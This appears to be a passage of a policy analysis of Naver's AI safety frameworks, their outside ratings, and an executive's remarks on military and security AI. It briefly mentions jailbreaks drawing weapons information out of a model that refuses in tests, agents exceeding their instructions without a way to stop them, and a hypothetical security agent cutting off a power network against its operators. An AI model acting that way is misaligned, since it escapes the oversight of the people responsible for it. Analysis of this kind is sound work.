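Naver presented the framework as part of its plan to sell sovereign AI abroad. In the press release, *NAVER Unveils AI Safety Framework to Build Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem*, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon argues that HyperCLOVA X has proven that cultural and geopolitical contexts affect an AI system's safety as well as its performance. She promises to keep improving the framework as Naver expands into foreign markets. Naver planned to develop models with governments and companies in other countries, identify risks specific to each culture and build tests for them.

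That approach works better for social bias than for catastrophic risk. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous in any language, and Naver does not explain how local culture affects the risk of human disempowerment.

The Korean press largely repeated the company's account. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in South Korea and described the scale and the matrix. It quoted Choi but no outside expert, and did not mention the missing thresholds.

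Sung does not appear in the press release or in this coverage, and no 2024 remark by him on the framework was found. Lee announced it, Choi presented it, and a company lawyer later described it abroad. Naver's division of labour may again explain his silence, but it is more notable here than on ethics in general because a quarterly review of frontier models would cover his division's work.

On 19 August 2024 Naver published *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, a more informal account of its priorities. It opens with *The Matrix* and *Iron Man*, then divides the risks into three groups. Naver calls the technology's limitations the "first and most immediate challenges" and includes among them hallucination, sensitive or biased training data, hate speech and unlicensed use of copyrighted work. The second group is misuse and the third is loss of control. Naver also describes red teaming in 14 areas,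 including factual errors and violence, and measures for that year's elections, such as disclaimers on AI-generated content and work on invisible watermarks.

The order fits the rest of Naver's work, most of which concerns false and offensive answers. It also means that Naver's safety framework has no procedure for the risk the company considers most immediate. The framework mentions technological limitations in only one sentence.

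The August post also describes loss of control differently. The framework describes systems that "spiral out of human control" as they advance, while the post says people may give AI too much power or leave decisions to it altogether. People could do this gradually, even with models that are barely improving, so a review triggered by a jump in performance would be a poor way to notice it. The post's answer to over-reliance is training courses for users.

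### Official events in Seoul and Geneva

On 26 November 2024, South Korea's science ministry held a conference on trustworthy AI, where Naver and five other Korean companies reported on their progress since May under the Seoul AI Business Pledge. According to The Korea Times (2024), 14 companies had made this voluntary pledge at a side event of the summit, agreeing to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit from AI. The pledge is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the conference was not an official check of Naver's framework against those commitments.

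The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety* reports that the six companies discussed risk management plans, research and internal governance, but gives no details of what Naver told the audience. The keynote speaker, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for government support for risk assessments that produce measurable results. Naver's framework had no such measure. A ministry official said that policy would build on private-sector autonomy and that the government would set up an AI safety institute, so Naver faced little official pressure to add such a measure.

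In December Park Woo-cheol, a Naver lawyer, described the company's policies at an event at the United Nations office in Geneva. He is apparently the Woochul Park who had helped give the ethics session at DAN 23. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*, his talk was mainly about CHEC, the internal ethics consultation. He argued that principles become trivial unless the people who write them understand how teams plan and build services. He also mentioned the safety framework, among other policies.

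One of the event's hosts was Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative, which Naver names in the framework as a partner. The initiative's director, Lim Yong, praised the event for offering "actionable strategies" on human rights and technology, but his praise appeared in Naver's own statement and is not an independent judgement of the framework.

### Comparisons and grades from abroad

Organisations that compare companies' safety policies were more critical. The frameworks were due in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, concluded that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the commitments. It gave no company more than a B-minus and gave six an F. Its press release does not include Naver's grade. Naver had at least published a framework on time, whereas METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists Mistral AI, Inflection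 AI and four other signatories as having none.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also compares twelve companies' frameworks. It finds five of nine elements in Naver's: safeguards for deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and plans for updates. The missing four are capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such efforts, a model that refuses to discuss weapons may pass a test even though a jailbreak would get the information out.

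Naver's was the only one of the twelve frameworks with nothing on the security of model weights. Cohere, a Canadian company, had four of the nine elements, and Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA had five each. Naver's framework does name loss of control as a risk, unlike those of some larger companies, such as Meta.

The most detailed assessment is by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas:

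| Area | Naver | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 7% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% |
| Governance | 18% | 20% |
| Overall | 10% | 18% |

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, just below Naver. Naver lost marks for having no model of how a risk could turn into harm, no reasons for leaving out dangers such as nuclear weapons and manipulation, and no trigger for pausing development. It scored 90 percent for how often it evaluates models and 90 percent for the role of a board committee. Only OpenAI matched its score for the committee's role.

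Those two marks carry a good deal of Naver's result. Under the researchers' weights, evaluation frequency counts for 1.25 percent of the total and the board committee for 2.5 percent, so together they contribute

$$0.9\times1.25 + 0.9\times2.5 \approx 3.4$$

of Naver's 10 points. The mark for frequency looks generous. Stelling and colleagues themselves ask what Naver means by "performance", and they do not discuss the possibility that HyperCLOVA X belongs to the level without any evaluation cycle.

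The researchers scored only what each company had written in its framework, so Naver's low total does not measure everything it does on safety. Its red teaming and bias research earned little credit. The researchers also describe their standard as aspirational. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. But Naver scored about half the median under the same rules, and METR, using a much simpler checklist, also placed it near the bottom. By December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks, while the Naver document in both comparisons was still the one from June 2024.

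## Safety Framework 2.0 and Sung's statements on agents, security and defence, 2025 to 2026

On 7 July 2026, Naver replaced its 2024 framework with ASF 2.0, which deals with services such as search and shopping and has no procedure for loss of control. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. No remark by Sung about ASF 2.0 was found. His statements from 2025 and 2026 concern military AI, cybersecurity and models that can process images and sound.

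### From the model to the service

In ASF 2.0, Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is its business strategy of building AI into services that people already use, which it calls "On-Service AI". Naver has launched a shopping agent and an AI search service, AI Tab, and plans more agents for particular fields. It argues that the same model can carry different risks in different services. Invented details do little harm in an answer about a film, but a lot in an answer about medicines.

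The second reason is that one service may now combine several models, including models from other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large model typically handled every request. Suppose that one model summarises customer reviews of a toy and another uses the summary to write a recommendation. If the first leaves out a warning about small parts, the second will recommend the toy to the parents of a baby. Each model might pass its own safety test, and only a test of the whole service would reveal the problem.

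The third is the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver uses the law's category of "high-impact AI" to decide which services need the most care. This is a change from 2023, when its chief executive asked for room to self-regulate.

Lee So-hyun (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Song told the forum the task now went "beyond simply making a single model safe". That is a good reason to add rules for services, but it does not explain why Naver dropped its rules for models, since every service that uses a model able to explain how to make a nerve agent has that ability too.

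### Three groups and three values

ASF 2.0 protects users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver does not define the ecosystem, but it presumably includes the sellers on Naver's shopping site. For each group, Naver wants to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value and prevent unjust discrimination. Combining the three groups with the three aims gives nine kinds of risk, which Naver lists without examples.

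Accuracy is not one of the three values. An invented story about King Sejong causes no physical or financial harm, so it has no obvious place among the nine categories. However, Naver promises safety evaluations that look for "harmful or inaccurate outputs" before and after launch. This improves on the 2024 framework, which had no procedure for false answers. Privacy has no category of its own either, although it is one of Naver's five ethics principles.

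### The impact matrix and a shopping agent

Naver then sorts each service by the area in which people use it, how widely they use it, and how much harm it could do. The "special domain" covers the areas that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, and all other areas are general.

| Service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards |
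| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low | Sets up safety measures, then deals with problems after launch |

Naver does not publish its rating for the shopping agent. The Asia Business Daily's *'Agent N' Assists with Search and Shopping on Naver* describes an office worker who asks the agent for running clothes. The agent bases its suggestions on information such as his search history and past purchases.

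Shopping probably belongs to the general domain. It is harder to decide whether the use is broad or narrow, because the agent has one task but might recommend anything from running shorts to food supplements and children's car seats. The possible harm varies just as much. Unsuitable shorts waste a little money, while a supplement that reacts badly with a customer's medicine could injure them. If the agent favoured certain sellers, the others would lose income, and if it showed women more expensive versions of the same goods, it would discriminate.

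A team could therefore rate the agent "low" if it thinks mainly of running clothes, or "notable" if it thinks of supplements. Naver sets no threshold for "broad" or "high", so the matrix has the same weakness as the 2024 one. The rating may matter less than it seems, because Naver requires safety measures before launch at both levels.

### CHEC 2.0 and the AI Safety Center

To apply these rules, Naver has extended CHEC, its ethics consultation, to cover safety. Under CHEC 2.0, the team that builds a service works with safety staff from planning until after launch. Naver used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab, which opened in June 2026. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, reports that AI Tab runs on a search model based on HyperCLOVA X and has passed 10 million users.

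The safety staff belong to the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The Center advises and trains the teams that build models and services, and the board still makes the final decisions. The Future AI Center, which previously handled safety, also houses Naver's AI research lab. Separating safety work from research should make it easier for safety staff to object to a product. Naver says the new Center is independent, but does not say whether it can stop a launch by itself.

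### What Naver changed and what it dropped

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | AI systems, especially large models | Services, including those that combine models |
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Nine combinations of group and value |
| Timing of reviews | Every three months for frontier AI, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
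| Strictest decision | Do not deploy | Assess before launch and keep evaluating |
| Safety staff | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Reporting | No promise to publish results | Regular progress reports |

Naver says it based the nine risks on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework. They would still cover a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon, as a threat to the lives of members of society. They do not include loss of control, which was in the 2024 framework. Naver does not explain why it left this risk out or say whether it still reviews frontier models every three months.

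The matrix no longer has a cell for systems that Naver must not release. Naver says it will use evaluations to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, which implies that some could fail. But it publishes neither the standards nor the consequences of failing. ASF 2.0 meets Naver's Seoul commitments better than the earlier framework did on staffing and openness, but it is weaker on what happens when a risk is too high and still lacks thresholds for intolerable risk.

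Naver has started to report results. In September 2026 it published an AI Safety Progress Report with examples of ASF 2.0 in use, according to Jung Seung-won (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports that the work covered 110 risks and 10,000 checks. The number of checks the services failed would be more informative than these figures, which measure effort.

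No outside expert's assessment of ASF 2.0 was found. Yoo Sun-hee (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, compares Naver and Kakao, another large Korean internet company, with foreign developers that have brought in outside evaluators. She describes both Korean companies as combining internal and external checks. In ASF 2.0, Naver promises to seek advice from independent experts, which is less demanding than letting them test a model and publish their findings.

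A short passage at the end covers agents. Naver notes that AI services now "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users" and gives its shopping agent as an example. It promises to look for new risks as agents develop, but does not say which actions an agent must ask permission for or how someone could stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. These are small-scale versions of the loss-of-control problem that Naver removed from the framework.

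### Sung in 2025: data, exports and a brain that has only read books

Sung made his 2025 statements while Naver Cloud was competing in a science ministry project to develop a national AI model. Five teams were taking part, and only two were due to remain by 2027. On 11 August he set out his plans in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Sung Nakho, Executive Vice President of Naver Cloud*. He wanted to build "omnimodal" models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text, so that people who are bad at phrasing questions could still use AI. He also wanted to export AI to countries that do not wish to depend on the United States or on big technology companies.

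In this interview, Sung presented a shortage of data as the danger. He said that workers in Chinese factories wear smart glasses that record everything, and that South Korea should consider relaxing its own data rules. "Without data, there is no AI," he argued. He did not discuss how such recording would affect the workers' privacy.

The interview also includes nothing from him on errors, misuse or decisions that people should keep for themselves. This matters because he proposed a marketplace where other companies would offer agents for healthcare, law and education, fields where bad advice can do serious harm. ASF 2.0, published a year later, covers AI that Naver "develops and uses", and it is unclear who would check another company's medical agent.

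On 30 December Sung presented Naver Cloud's first results. The Asia Business Daily reports in *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"... Naver Cloud Targets On-Site AX with "Omnimodal* that he compared a language model to "a brain that has only read books and studied". Such a model knows a lot but has never seen, heard or touched anything. He gave the example of a chart in a factory, which a text-only model needs other software to turn into words. That conversion loses some of the chart's meaning.

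This is the closest he comes to discussing errors in these four statements. He treats lost meaning as a problem of usefulness and cost, and the report of his talk does not cover misuse or human decisions. His argument is reasonable for charts, although a model that reads images can also misread them. It is not reasonable for false answers like the one about King Sejong's MacBook, which had nothing to do with missing senses.

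### AI for the whole military

Naver Cloud moved further into defence in 2026. In June it showed HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for drones and tactical vehicles, and said it wanted to help bring AI to every branch of the South Korean military by 2030 (Ko, *Naver Cloud to support AI transformation across all military branches by 2030*, 2026). Naver also began working with Korea Aerospace Industries, an aircraft maker, hoping to speed up the development of unmanned aircraft and AI pilots. Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, called self-reliance in defence technology "directly linked to national sovereignty", according to Edaily. In July Naver Cloud agreed with Korea University to develop AI for command and control (OECD, *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, 2026).

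At a seminar in Seoul on trustworthy defence AI on 2 September, Sung said the military should treat AI as intelligence for the whole organisation rather than as a component of individual weapons. Kim Dong-won (2026) gives the fullest account in *성낙호 네이버클라우드 총괄 "국방 AI, 개별 적용 넘어 군 전체 '전력 지능화' 필요"*. Drones and robots would send their observations to a command system, which would combine them into a judgement and send it back to the field. AI would also sort the data from sentries and sensors so that soldiers would not have to review all of it.

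He worries here about fragmented information and delay. He argued that the system loses its speed if people recheck every step. In his view, AI should do what it can without human intervention, and people should make the final judgement. He added that safety must not be a reason to slow AI down. This is the only one of the four statements in which he says what people should decide. Kim reports nothing from him on errors or misuse.

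Keeping the final judgement for people is a real safeguard, but its value depends on what reaches them. Suppose that one program identifies an object in a drone's video, a second merges this with other reports and a third recommends a response. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

or 86 percent of cases. A commander who sees only the recommendation may not notice that the first program took a fishing boat for a landing craft. Checking the earlier steps could catch the mistake, but this is the sort of checking that Sung wants to reduce. He would need to say which automated steps are reliable enough to go unchecked, and how the military would find out.

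### Security models and two meanings of "control"

The next day the science ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the consortium has 32 members and will get up to 256 Nvidia B200 processors for ten months. Naver plans to use 4,000 processors to train its own part, so the project is also a large commercial investment.

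Sung and Kim Jin-hwi, who heads security strategy at Naver Cloud, described the project to reporters on 10 September. *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026) reports that the consortium will build two 700-billion-parameter models. Naver's will specialise in defending computer systems and LG's in simulating attacks on them, so that each can test the other. The plan also includes an agent that sets its own objectives, chooses and runs security tools, and checks the results.

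Sung warned that South Korea "could lose control over critical data and traffic" if it relied entirely on foreign security models, and said this dependence could cost the country tens of trillions of won (ten trillion won is several billion dollars). He expects demand for AI that defends against hostile traffic, so he is considering misuse by attackers. The article does not quote him on misuse of the consortium's own models, their errors or when a person should approve the agent's actions.

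"Control" here means national control of data and infrastructure, whereas the 2024 framework covered human control of AI systems. A country can have one kind without the other. If a Korean security agent cut off a power company's network against the operators' wishes, they would have lost control of an entirely Korean system. Korean engineers could also approve every action of an American model and still lose access to it if the supplier ended the service.

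Owning a model gives some human control over it, because the owner can inspect it, change it and switch it off. But this only works if someone notices a problem before the agent does the damage. Sung's warning about dependence on foreign suppliers is sensible, but it should not count as a statement about AI escaping human control.

### Does being behind the frontier excuse Naver?

There is a fair case for Naver's priorities. Judging by the available test results, HyperCLOVA X is not among the most advanced models, which are the only ones the Seoul commitments cover. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would probably get more from a stronger model made elsewhere. Naver's services reach tens of millions of people, who are much more likely to face a false answer or a bad recommendation than a catastrophe, so a safety team with limited time can reasonably start with the more likely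 harms.

Companies developing frontier AI are also writing the rules for it. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards, which could start work in late 2026 or early 2027. Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told the reporter that the country must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it if it wants a say in international rules. On that view, Naver's being behind is a reason for it to build up its testing of dangerous capabilities.

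Military and security work weakens Naver's case further, because harm depends on what a system can do in the world as well as on how clever it is. Judging by its name, SEED 4B has about 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but a mistake by a model in a drone could kill someone. OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* lists SEED 4B as a possible future hazard that has caused no harm. An AI system wrote that entry, so it carries little weight as expert judgement, but the reasoning is sound. Naver makes the same argument in ASF 2.0, that risk depends on the service. Its examples there are all consumer products, and it does not say whether military contracts go through CHEC 2.0.

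The security project's consortium plans to release its work in July 2027 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Small security companies would benefit. Han does not make clear whether the release includes LG's attack model, but even a defensive model may help attackers, because the weaknesses it finds for repair can also be exploited.

The 2024 matrix did not allow the open release of a special-purpose system, but ASF 2.0 has no such rule. Once people have downloaded a model, Naver cannot recall it the way it can withdraw a shopping agent that proves unsafe.
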